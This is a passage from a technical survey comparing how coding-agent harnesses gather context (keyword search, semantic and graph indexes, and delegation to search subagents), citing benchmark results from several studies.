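However, *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) argues that new model capabilities bring new problems for people who build harnesses. When context windows grew to a million tokens, many developers hoped to put everything in the prompt and stop selecting material. The longer contexts then left more room for errors, irrelevant facts and conflicting instructions. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in a Pokémon game looking for tea, an item that only a later remake requires.

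Old instructions can also hold back a new model. Anthropic gives the example of a rule requiring Claude to split every large change into single-file edits. The rule may have kept an earlier model on track, but it would prevent a newer model from making coordinated changes, which the newer model handles well. Anthropic recommends reviewing such instructions every three to six months.

### How much text one call returns

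A tool that reads files can return a few lines or the whole file. A short excerpt saves tokens but can leave out a definition or comment that changes the meaning of the code, and the agent then needs more calls to find it. SWE-agent did best when the tool returned 100 lines. A file used to illustrate SWE-agent has 3,093 lines. At about ten tokens per line, the whole file would fill almost a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token context window, but only about 3% of a one-million-token window. The choice therefore matters less than it did, although the model still has to process those tokens at every later step.

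Cline's agent reads files in full. Pash argues that this lets it see the imports and follow a coherent line of thought, whereas an index would return disconnected fragments. An agent with a shell can choose how much of a file to read, using commands such as `head` and `tail` to read only the beginning or end.

Search results raise a similar problem, because a harness that cuts a long list after a fixed number of lines may remove the match that matters. SWE-agent avoided this by returning no matches if there were more than 50 and prompting the model for a more specific query. This keeps the context short and prevents the agent from mistaking a partial list for a complete one, but it adds a step. Other harnesses write long results to a file instead.

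Harness designers also have to choose how long a result stays in the context. To remove irrelevant and outdated text, SWE-agent reduced all but the last five observations to one line each, and it resolved nine more issues than when it kept everything. mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history and only adds to the end, which makes runs easier to inspect and suits prompt caching better.

### Errors, parallel calls and limits

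When a keyword search finds nothing, the usual Linux command prints nothing. A model could interpret the empty output as a failed command, so SWE-agent returned a message that the command had run successfully and produced no output. If the model wrote a malformed command, the harness returned an explanation of the error and a request to try again. Once the model wrote a valid command, the harness removed all but the first of these error messages from the context.

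The harness also checked the syntax of each edit and rejected edits that introduced serious errors. Such checks matter because mistakes tend to come in groups. Yang and colleagues found that an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. mini-SWE-agent has no special editor, but its harness returns format errors and timeouts to the model.

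SWE-agent issued one command at a time, but many current models can write several tool calls in one response, and the harness returns all the results together. In the ten-step search worked out earlier, calling the tools one at a time processes 165,000 input tokens. Calling them in pairs takes six model calls and 90,000 input tokens, and calling all ten at once takes two model calls and 30,000. Caching narrows the difference in price, but fewer model calls also save time.

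However, calls in the same batch can't use each other's results. In the bookkeeping example, the agent could have opened issue 412 and listed recent commits at the same time, but it had to read the thread before it could search for the error message. Parallel calls are therefore more useful at the start of a search, when there are several obvious places to look, than in the middle, when each result determines where to look next.

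A limit on steps, time or money keeps a failing run from continuing indefinitely, but it can also cut off a run that would have succeeded. SWE-agent had a budget of $4 per issue and submitted whatever edits it had made when it reached that limit. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Among runs that resolved their issue, 93% finished within the budget, compared with 69% of all runs. Yang and colleagues concluded that a larger budget would probably not help much. Their finding was for GPT-4 Turbo, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra steps. Some harnesses also interrupt the agent when they detect repeated calls.

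Within these limits, the model usually decides when it has read enough, but a developer can take over part of that decision. In Cline, the agent gathers information in a planning mode and edits in a separate acting mode, so a person can look at the plan before any code changes. A prompt can also require a minimum amount of searching. In CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), agents with access to both an index and local files skipped the index whenever the issue named specific files, until the prompt required them to query it first. Going straight to a named file is efficient for a simple bug, but risky if the person who reported the bug named the wrong file.

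### The costs that defenders concede

Anthropic acknowledges that exploring files during a run is slower than retrieving prepared data, and that an agent without good guidance can waste context on dead ends. Cherny likewise says that searching without an index takes longer and uses more tokens. Pash accepts that an index makes sense for a product with a low fixed subscription price, or for high-volume tasks such as reviewing thousands of code changes, where reading whole files would cost too much.

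Raw search results can also overwhelm the agent. Anthropic warns that searching for a vague pattern across a billion lines of code would fill the context window before the agent started its task. Even a search for an exact name can return thousands of matches if the name is common, and the agent has to open them to tell them apart. Anthropic recommends starting the agent in the relevant subfolder, excluding generated files from searches, and connecting it to a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a function call to its definition. A language server returns only references to the same function, not to others with the same name. To do this, it keeps its own record of the names in the code, which in a sense brings back an index, although this one stays on the developer's machine and updates as the files change.

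For codebases with an unusual layout, Anthropic also suggests a short file describing each top-level folder. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such overviews did not help agents reach the right files sooner, but they tested Python repositories, where listing the folders may be enough. An overview could be more useful in a company codebase with hundreds of folders whose names mean little to an outsider.

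The hardest drawback to avoid is that the agent has to guess the right word. offnote's *The Surprising Return of Boring Tools* recommends the command-line search tool ripgrep but concedes that it cannot detect that "send mail" and "dispatch notification" are related. However, code contains many links between such terms, including imports, tests and error messages. An agent that finds the function for sending mail may see that it calls another one for notifications. The agent can also try several synonyms, though each wrong guess may use up a step.

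This defense is weaker for issue threads and commit messages, which people write in their own words. If the user in the bookkeeping example had reported that "wide statements no longer load", without copying the error message, a search for "wide" might have found nothing in the code. Searching the issues for it would miss an earlier report about "files with extra fields", and no import or function call links the two threads.

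## The case for a prebuilt index, and how it compares with keyword search

Semantic search could connect the complaint about wide statements with the earlier report about extra fields, because texts with similar meanings usually have similar numerical representations. Computing these representations for a whole repository takes time, so a program computes them in advance and stores them in an index.

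### How semantic search works

Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, describes the usual way to build and search an index in its documentation page *Semantic & agentic search*. The editor splits the code into passages such as functions and classes. It uses an embedding model, a type of neural network, to convert each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, and stores the vectors in a database. When the agent searches, the same model converts the query into a vector, and the database returns the passages with the most similar vectors.

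A common measure of similarity between a query vector q and a passage vector c is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query "wide statements no longer load" becomes (0.9, 0.4), a report about extra fields becomes (0.8, 0.5), and a passage about printing invoices becomes (0.1, 0.9). The query's similarity is 0.99 to the report and 0.50 to the invoice passage, so the report ranks first even though it shares no words with the query.

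*Evaluating Semantic and Quality-Aware Retrieval for Source Code Repositories* (2026) explains that comparing a query with every stored vector takes time proportional to the number of passages. Large indexes therefore often use an approximate search, which skips most comparisons but occasionally misses a close match.

Some tools keep a vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage. The score is then

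score(q, c) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · cⱼ)

The search matches each query token to the most similar token in the passage and adds up the similarities. An unusual name in the query can still match the same name in the code, a detail that a single vector might lose. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) use colgrep, a tool of this kind that one of them developed. It runs entirely on the user's machine, which answers Cherny's objection that an index gives a third party access to a company's code.

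An index also has to be updated as the code changes. Cursor updates its index every five minutes and processes only the changed files. On the largest repositories, users once had to wait hours before they could run a first query. In January 2026, Cursor announced that reusing a teammate's index had cut this wait to seconds.

Other weaknesses come from the method itself. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) note that splitting the code can separate a class from its methods, and that similarity is an imprecise way to follow a dependency, such as from a class to its parent, because the code already gives the exact name.

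### Graphs of calls and imports

A graph index is designed for following dependencies. It records the links between files, classes and functions. The graph in *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) has four kinds of link, which show that one part of the code contains, imports, calls or inherits from another. A parser can extract such links without a language model.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) evaluates CodeGraph, an open-source tool that also records which tests cover which code and refreshes its index when the agent edits a file. An agent can query it for a function's source code or for the names and locations of the function's callers. In the bookkeeping program, such a query could show whether previews and full imports use the same column check.

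*Codebase-Memory* (2026) compared an agent that used a graph index with one that used keyword search and file reading, using Claude Opus 4.6 and one repository in each of 31 programming languages. The agent with the graph reached 90% of the other agent's quality score with about a tenth of the tokens and 2.3 tool calls per question instead of 4.8. Building the index for a repository with 49,000 nodes took six seconds. The first author graded the answers, so the quality comparison is less reliable than the token counts. The agent without the graph did better on questions that required the full source code or a complete list of the places that call a function.

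Agents do not always use a graph when they have one. In a pilot on 20 tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) gave an agent an optional tool for looking up calls in the code, but the agent typically used keyword search instead. In the same study, LocAgent, an agent built around a graph, scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Lite, 23.7 points below an agent that began with keyword search. The researchers then wrote the graph's links into the code as short comments, so that keyword search would return them. *LARGER* (2026) also delivers graph information through the agent's existing keyword search.

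### The case from Cursor and other vendors

Defenders of semantic search argue mainly that it lets an agent find code whose wording the agent cannot guess. In Cursor's example, the question "where do we handle authentication?" can lead the agent to a file named `middleware/session.ts` that never contains the word "authentication". They also argue that the agent reads less, because one good query replaces a series of keyword guesses whose results would stay in the context. Building an index also does some of the exploration of a repository in advance, so the agent doesn't have to repeat it in every run.

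Cursor still uses keyword search alongside semantic search. According to its documentation, the agent searches for exact names with keywords. For a question about behavior, it starts with semantic search and then uses keywords to fill in the details.

Cursor published its own tests of this combination in November 2025. Adding semantic search to keyword search raised accuracy by an average of 12.5% on the company's internal benchmark of questions about code. Aigazine's *Semantic search boosts accuracy across top AI models*, a second-hand report, gives gains of 6.5% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.5% for Cursor's own model, Composer. In its notes on a conference talk, AI Engineer (2026) points out that Cursor's results come from a vendor's internal evaluation, not a public benchmark.

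Cursor also tested semantic search on its users. ZenML's *Enhancing AI coding agent performance with custom semantic search* (2025) reports that users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when the agent had semantic search, and 2.6% more in repositories with at least 1,000 files. Without semantic search, users sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up requests. These effects are small, but as AI Engineer notes, many requests benefit little from semantic search, so the average can understate the gains on requests that need it.

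Cursor trained its embedding model on agent behavior, while the index that Claude Code's developers rejected used an off-the-shelf product. This difference may be one reason the two companies reached opposite conclusions.

Later evidence from vendors is less favorable to indexes. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that semantic search reduced the time per task by 2% with no change in quality. By July 2026, a Cursor user had noticed that the agent ran only keyword searches and file reads, although the editor showed the code as fully indexed. In the forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that this was expected, explaining that newer models such as Composer 2.5 are tuned for keyword search, which is often faster and more accurate for a repository of about 250 files. Such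 models may do well with keyword search partly because they were trained to use it, so Cursor's change of approach does not show that an index is useless.

### Literal and paraphrased evidence

Semantic search has a large lead over keyword search on code search benchmarks, yet many agents do well with keywords. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using 1,265 descriptions of code changes in ten Python repositories. Some were issue statements from SWE-bench Verified, and the rest were pull requests (proposed code changes with a title and description). Each search method ranked the repository's files for each description, and the source files that the developers had edited counted as correct. The keyword method was BM25, which ranks texts by how often they contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight.

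Part of semantic search's lead over BM25 came from how researchers set up the tests. Embedding models need short passages, and benchmarks often give BM25 the same passages, although it works better on whole files. On the issue statements, switching BM25 to whole files cut the lead from 0.121 to 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean correct files rank nearer the top. Counting edited test files as correct raised the lead to 0.165, because semantic search puts test files first more often.

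| Source of the query | Semantic search | BM25 | BM25 with likely names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue statements | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

The remaining lead depended on the query's wording. One change concerned `reset_index`, a function in the data analysis library pandas. When the description stated the fault in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and semantic search ranked it seventh. The original title contained the words "DOC" and "docs", so BM25 favored documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while semantic search ranked it first.

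To measure this effect, Xue and colleagues took the rarest word that each query shared with a correct file. If n of a repository's N passages contain a word, its rarity is roughly log(N/n). Among 1,000 passages, a word that occurs in 500 has a rarity of 0.7, and a name that occurs in two has a rarity of 6.2. Semantic search scored 0.125 higher than keyword search in the quarter of queries with the lowest rarity, and 0.046 lower in the quarter with the highest. This pattern holds on average, but rarity predicts little about a single query.

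For the last column of the table, a language model read each query and added names, file hints and error terms that the code was likely to contain. BM25 then moved ahead of semantic search in every group, although the lead was statistically clear only for the issue statements. Adding search phrases in ordinary prose did not have this effect. An agent that tries likely function names does much the same thing, which helps explain why it can often manage without an index. But the model may have known these popular repositories from its training, so its guesses could be worse for a company's private code.

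Each method also finds files that the other misses. BM25 did better on 24% of the issue statements, and neither classifiers nor language models could predict which ones. Combining both rankings worked better than choosing between them. In the method that Xue and colleagues used, reciprocal rank fusion, each file receives

1 / (k + rank in the first list) + 1 / (k + rank in the second list)

where k is a constant, often 60. A file in fifth place on both lists scores 0.031 and beats one in first place on one list and fortieth on the other, which scores 0.026. On the queries used to develop the method, the combination scored 0.609, compared with 0.550 for semantic search and 0.507 for BM25. On 539 new queries it kept a smaller lead over semantic search, 0.551 to 0.533.

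The choice of search tool mattered much less when an agent did the searching. On 96 tasks, Xue and colleagues gave the same model a shell with keyword search, a keyword index, a semantic index or a program that chose between them. The share of tasks in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about four percentage points. On 30 of the tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% across four setups that used three different models.

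All these searches covered code files. Semantic search may have a larger advantage on issue threads and commit messages, where a model has no fixed names to guess.

### Harness and delivery

Sen and colleagues compared keyword and semantic search inside complete agents. They used 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find facts in long chat histories, such as a user's preferences or the order of two events. They also extracted dated events from the chats and made them searchable. The keyword tool matched patterns and ranked results by the number of matches. The semantic tool retrieved passages from a vector index, then reordered them with a second scoring step.

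Each of five models ran in Chronos, a harness from the same research group, and in its maker's command-line harness (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI). The harness either placed the results in the context or wrote them to a file that the agent had to open. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Correct answers | Semantic, direct | Keyword, direct | Semantic, in a file | Keyword, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
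| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6% | 93.1% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 76.7% | 83.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 44.0% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 81.9% | 89.7% | 75.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9% | 93.1% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 82.8% | 91.4% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
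| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 75.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9% | 86.2% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 67.2% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 68.1% |

With direct results, keyword search beat semantic search in all ten pairs of model and harness, by margins from two questions to 23 percentage points. Sen and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers often depend on an exact date, number or phrase in the chat. Semantic search can also return passages that are on the right topic but do not contain the answer.

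The harness made as much difference as the search method. With direct keyword results, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% of the questions correctly in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. Chronos may have had an advantage because it started every run with 15 passages from the vector index, even when the agent could then use only keyword search. Half of the keyword results therefore include some semantic search. Keyword search also did better in the five pairs without those passages.

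Writing the search results to a file cut GPT-5.4's score with keyword search in Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%. The agent had to open the file, find the relevant lines and use them in its answer, and it could fail at any of these steps even if the search had succeeded. File delivery lowered the keyword search score in nine of the ten pairs and left it unchanged in the other. It raised the semantic search score in five pairs and lowered it in five, and semantic search scored higher than keyword search in half of the pairs.

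Keyword search's advantage here may not hold in general. Sen and colleagues studied chat histories, and they caution that the results may differ for code. Their figures also conflict. A second experiment varied the number of irrelevant chat sessions, and its condition with complete histories appears to use the same setup as the direct results in the table. Yet in that condition, Opus 4.6 with keyword search in Claude Code scored 94.0%, not 76.7%, and semantic search won in five of the nine pairs tested. Sen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the result of ten wins out of ten may not be repeatable.

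### Strength of the model

An agent has to choose its searches and judge what they return, which may be too much for a weak model. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about code. The current version has 720 questions about 15 Python repositories, and more than three quarters of the questions require information from several files. Six models answered from memory, from passages supplied by a retrieval system, or as agents that explored the repository themselves in SWE-agent or OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each answer out of 100.

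| Average score | No context | Better of two retrieval methods | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.8 | 64.9 | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54.6 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 67.7 | 66.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.4 | 66.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

Retrieval helped every model. Working as an agent brought little further benefit to the smallest, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which scored one point higher in OpenHands and more than seven points lower in SWE-agent. Peng and colleagues conclude that planning and tool use remain difficult for smaller models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, gained nothing further either, so size doesn't fully explain the result.

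The models that improved did so mostly by giving more complete answers, though their answers were often less clear. The benchmark may also slightly favor retrieval, because a model drafted the reference answers from retrieved passages before experts revised them.

The experiment changed two things at once, because the agents could search repeatedly, while the retrieval systems supplied their passages in advance. On SWE-QA, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested an agent that could query an index repeatedly. It answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for a design that delegated keyword search to a subagent.

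Lasbordes and colleagues compared the two search tools within the same kind of agent, using models with fewer than two billion parameters. Each agent had ten turns to name the files that an issue concerned. One version had a shell for keyword search and file reading, and the other also had colgrep. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of the correct files that the agent found was:

| Recall of files | Python, keyword | Python, colgrep | Seven other languages, keyword | Seven other languages, colgrep |
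|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.1% | 56.5% | 14.3% | 43.2% |
| After training on examples | 60.9% | 71.7% | 36.5% | 54.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.6% | 72.7% | 49.1% | 52.8% |

An untrained small model struggled to guess the right keywords and did much better when it could describe the code it needed. Training the model on another model's searches, and then on the success of its own, narrowed the gap between the two approaches from 30 points to two on the Python tasks. The agent with colgrep still used 29.1% fewer tokens and took 44.1% less time per run on an ordinary processor. However, the fully trained keyword agent was better at naming the exact class or function within a file. For functions, its combined score for precision and recall was 25.1%, compared with 9.5% for the agent with colgrep.

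### Nine bugs in Kubernetes

In the test that CNCF published, agents had to propose fixes for bugs. In April 2026, an engineer gave three agents running Claude Opus 4.6 nine bug reports from Kubernetes, a system with millions of lines of code for running software across many computers. One agent could see only passages from an index, another had to query the index before it could read local files, and the third had only local files and simple search tools. Each had five minutes per bug. The index combined BM25 with semantic search, so the test compares an index with direct access to files, not semantic search with keyword search.

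| Average per bug | Index only | Index, then files | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 16 s | 2 min 25 s | 2 min 24 s |
| Model calls | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tokens | 44,000 | 27,000 | 23,000 |
| All tokens processed | 187,000 | 264,000 | 189,000 |

The agent with only the index was nearly twice as fast as the others, although it took in almost twice as much new text as the agent with only local files. These two agents processed about the same total amount of text because the index agent made fewer model calls. Combining the two methods was the most expensive option.

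The engineer graded each patch against the developers' own fix but reported mostly qualitative results. When a report named the file, the function and the expected behavior, all three agents did well, and the one with local files did slightly better than the others. Their results differed more when the report was vague. On one bug, having to query the index first led an agent to the code that evaluates the relevant policy, and the agent produced a better-designed fix.

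Agents often found the first relevant file but missed other changes they needed to make. The agent with only the index corrected one sorting routine and missed a second that needed the same change. On another bug, both agents with local files saw a partial fix already in the code and stopped before finding the other change needed. On the largest bug, all three agents repaired the main fault but missed necessary changes in other files.

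## The case for delegating the search to a second agent

An index can shorten a search, but its results still stay in the agent's context for the rest of the run. Delegation keeps most of that material out. The main agent writes a request, such as "find out why the importer rejects the file in issue 412", and a subagent searches in its own context window and sends back only a short report.

When the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) needs a broad view of a codebase, it delegates to a subagent named Code Explorer, which can read files but not change them. Code Explorer might look up a class, read the file to see what the class depends on, and then trace where the rest of the project uses those dependencies. Such a search can turn up thousands of lines of code that the main agent doesn't have to process.

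### Reasons to delegate

Delegation saves more when the main agent has more work left after the search. In the earlier ten-step search, the observations came to 20,000 tokens. If the agent needs another 30 model calls to write and test a fix, the harness resends those observations each time, which adds 600,000 input tokens. Sending a 300-token report instead adds only 9,000. In general, replacing S tokens of observations with a report of r tokens saves the main agent k(S − r) input tokens over k later calls. An agent that only has to answer a question makes few calls after the search, so it saves little, and the user still pays for the subagent's work.

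Prompt caching makes the re-sent tokens cheaper, but they remain in the context. Delegating the search keeps its dead ends from the model that writes the fix, which should limit context rot.

A subagent can also be faster, because developers can build it to run many searches at once. Ordinary agents explore in many separate rounds even when they can make parallel calls. *FastContext* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 300 runs in which GPT-5.4 worked on real issues in a harness that allowed parallel calls. The median run took six rounds of exploration before its first edit.

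Finally, search is a narrow task, and a program can check the results. Developers can train a small, cheap model by scoring the files it finds against the files that programmers edited to fix a bug.

### Cognition's SWE-grep

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, released a subagent of this kind in October 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025), reports that the company's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context, but does not explain how the company arrived at that figure. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different measure. In their 300 runs, reading and searching took up 56% of the turns in which the agent used a tool and 47% of the agent's tokens.

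SWE-grep makes up to eight tool calls at a time for three turns and gives its answer in the fourth. Cognition found that going from four parallel calls to eight reduced the number of turns from six to four with no loss of quality. Pan and colleagues had SWE-grep return a list of files and line ranges instead of a written summary because a small, fast model can draw a wrong conclusion and mislead the stronger model that reads it. A summary is also hard to grade automatically, which would have complicated training.

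They trained the model by reinforcement learning. It attempted searches in real repositories and received a reward that depended on how well its files and lines matched a labeled answer. With precision P and recall R, the score is

F = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

which gives more weight to precision. A search with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with the two values reversed scores 0.44. Pan and colleagues chose this weighting because irrelevant code hurt the main agent more than missing code did, since the agent could usually find what was missing with a few more searches. However, the agent has to notice that something is missing, as it failed to do with issue 398 in the bookkeeping example.

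The published results for SWE-grep all come from Cognition, the company that sells it. On Cognition's internal test set, SWE-grep matched or beat frontier models at finding the right code and took about a tenth of the time. Some of the speed comes from the hardware, because the chip company Cerebras runs SWE-grep at 650 tokens per second, compared with 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Cognition also tested it as a subagent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a sample of difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent completed the same number of tasks in less time, so in this test the cleaner context did not help it solve more.

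### FastContext

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a similar subagent, FastContext, and its code in June 2026. It has three tools, for reading files, finding files by name and searching their text, and it also returns file paths and line ranges. They trained the smallest version, which has four billion parameters, on 2,954 examples taken from searches by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then with reinforcement learning. The main agent, mini-SWE-agent, could call FastContext when it needed to and could still search for itself.

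The table shows each main agent's score without and with this small subagent, followed by the change in the main agent's token use. The first two columns give the percentage of issues resolved, and the third gives the SWE-QA score.

| Main agent | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 → 74.7 (−26%) | 46.0 → 48.5 (−14%) | 81.3 → 82.0 (−50%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3 → 73.7 (−22%) | 17.5 → 22.5 (−18%) | 72.7 → 73.5 (−25%) |
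| Kimi K2.6 | 76.3 → 78.3 (−11%) | 31.0 → 33.5 (−9%) | 71.6 → 72.6 (−26%) |

All nine scores rose, but not by much. The largest gain, five points on SWE-bench Pro, is ten more tasks solved out of 200. The savings are clearer, even counting the subagent's tokens, which the table leaves out. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the total cost of running GPT-5.4 on the 300 multilingual tasks fell from $282 to $213, including less than $5 for the subagent.

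Training raised the small model's score for finding the edited files from 62.6 to 71.5, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. That is close to the 72.3 that GPT-5.4 scored in the same role. But as Lasbordes and colleagues point out about their own test, the files in one patch reflect only one possible solution and may omit other files that are useful to read.

### Other small models as subagents

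Other researchers have also found that cheaper models can do much of the searching. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, gave five models the same read-only tools and 999 tasks. The cheaper models used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than the best model and placed a correct file among their first three suggestions 78% to 94% as often. Al Awad and Ivanov advise choosing the search model according to what the main agent needs. A main agent that needs only a good starting point can use a cheaper searcher than one that relies on a complete list.

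*NINJA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the search itself among several agents. One chooses which files to search, and the others inspect the functions inside them in separate context windows. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way located the code behind an issue better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested small subagents on tasks that require edits, with Claude Code as the harness and GPT-6.1 Sol as the main model. In the normal setup, where GPT-6.1 Sol also ran the subagents, it solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks at $2.11 each. With a 27-billion-parameter model running the subagents, it again solved 29, and the main model's cost fell to $0.70 per task. With a two-billion-parameter model, it solved 30 at $0.71. However, the median task took 38 minutes with the 27-billion-parameter model, up from 25 in the normal setup.

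These results depended on a short instruction telling the main model to delegate investigation and testing but write the code changes itself. Without it, the main model solved only 22 tasks when the smallest model ran the subagents. Because the normal setup already used subagents, the experiment shows that cheap models can do this work, but not whether delegation is better than having one agent do everything.

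### Semantic search against a delegating agent

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues got much worse results for delegation in August 2026. They tested four models on the 720 SWE-QA questions, running each model in two kinds of agent. The first could view the repository's structure, query a semantic index and read files. The second was a planner that kept a task list and could search by keyword, read files and delegate exploration to a subagent running the same model.

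Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers out of 100, with 70 or more counting as correct and below 50 as a failure. To check the grading, three software engineers rated 800 of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 84% of cases.

| | Correct, semantic | Correct, delegating | Cost per correct answer, semantic | Cost per correct answer, delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
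| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

The agent with semantic search was more accurate and cheaper with every model. Building the indexes for all 15 repositories cost less than a dollar. The delegating agent was faster with the two Gemini 2.5 models and slower with the other two.

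Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues then sorted all 1,621 failures by cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 400. The percentages show each cause's share of that agent's failures:

| Cause of the failure | Semantic search | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-off between planner and subagent broke down | – | 41.8% (414) |
| The search never reached the right code | 53.6% (338) | 24.4% (242) |
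| The agent answered after little or no reading | 18.1% (114) | 6.0% (59) |
| The agent read the right file but misinterpreted it | 17.1% (108) | 5.4% (53) |
| The run cycled or stalled without an answer | 2.9% (18) | 13.5% (134) |
| Tool errors kept the agent from the material | 8.4% (53) | 8.9% (88) |

The hand-off consists of the planner's request, the subagent's report and the planner's use of that report. In 91% of the cases where the hand-off failed, the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, usually about the wrong part of the code. A user could not have detected the failure from the answer alone.

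Leaving out hand-off failures, the delegating agent failed 576 times and the agent with semantic search failed 631 times. Fewer of the delegating agent's failures came from missing or misreading the right code. The 414 runs labeled as hand-off failures might still have failed without a hand-off, since each failure has only one label and some of those questions may have been hard. The boundary between the categories is also uncertain, because if a subagent looks in the wrong place and reports what it found there, both the search and the hand-off have failed.

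### How much of the gap comes from delegation

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for most of the difference. With it, semantic search led by 49.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 to 10.6 for the other three models. Without it, the average gap falls from 19 points to about nine. Gemini 3 Flash made 45 tool calls per question in the delegating agent and nine in the other, but the study does not explain why it did so badly.

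Semantic search's lead also narrowed as repositories grew. In the largest repository, the mathematics library SymPy with about 861,000 lines of Python, semantic search still scored 13.7 points higher than the delegating agent on a 100-point scale. The delegating agent led only on the web framework Django, a medium-sized repository, by three points.

A more serious problem is that the two agents differed in their search tools as well as in delegation. Separating the two effects would require two more agents, one that searched with keywords but had no subagent and one whose subagent could query an index. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that developers choose between complete designs. That is reasonable for a practical comparison, but the 19-point gap does not measure the effect of delegation alone.

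On SWE-QA, Peng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same as a single agent in OpenHands as it did with retrieved passages, which suggests that the lack of an index is not the whole explanation. Delegation does not necessarily reduce accuracy either, since FastContext's delegated keyword search slightly raised scores on the same benchmark. The difference could be due to what the main agent received. FastContext gave it locations to read, whereas the planner in the other study received a condensed result. The studies also used different models, harnesses and graders, so this explanation remains untested.

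Delegation had little chance to help with these questions. Each run ended with an answer to a single question, so no long period of editing and testing followed in which a clean context would save tokens or prevent mistakes. The repositories did not change during the test, so the index could not go out of date. The delegating agent never used its subagent in 17% of its runs.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, isolated the effect of the hand-off more cleanly, though with web searches instead of code. They gave the same model the same search tool, either directly or through a subagent, and asked for sets of facts such as the release years of five books. For facts from before the models' training ended, average accuracy was 77% whether or not the model had to delegate. For newer facts, it was 75% when the model searched directly, 66% when it had to delegate,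 and 64% when it could choose whether to delegate.

The newer facts are more like a company's private code. But individual results varied widely around the average. On recent economic growth figures, GPT-5's score fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate, while the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, did better in six of eight tests when it had to delegate.

### How a hand-off loses a fact

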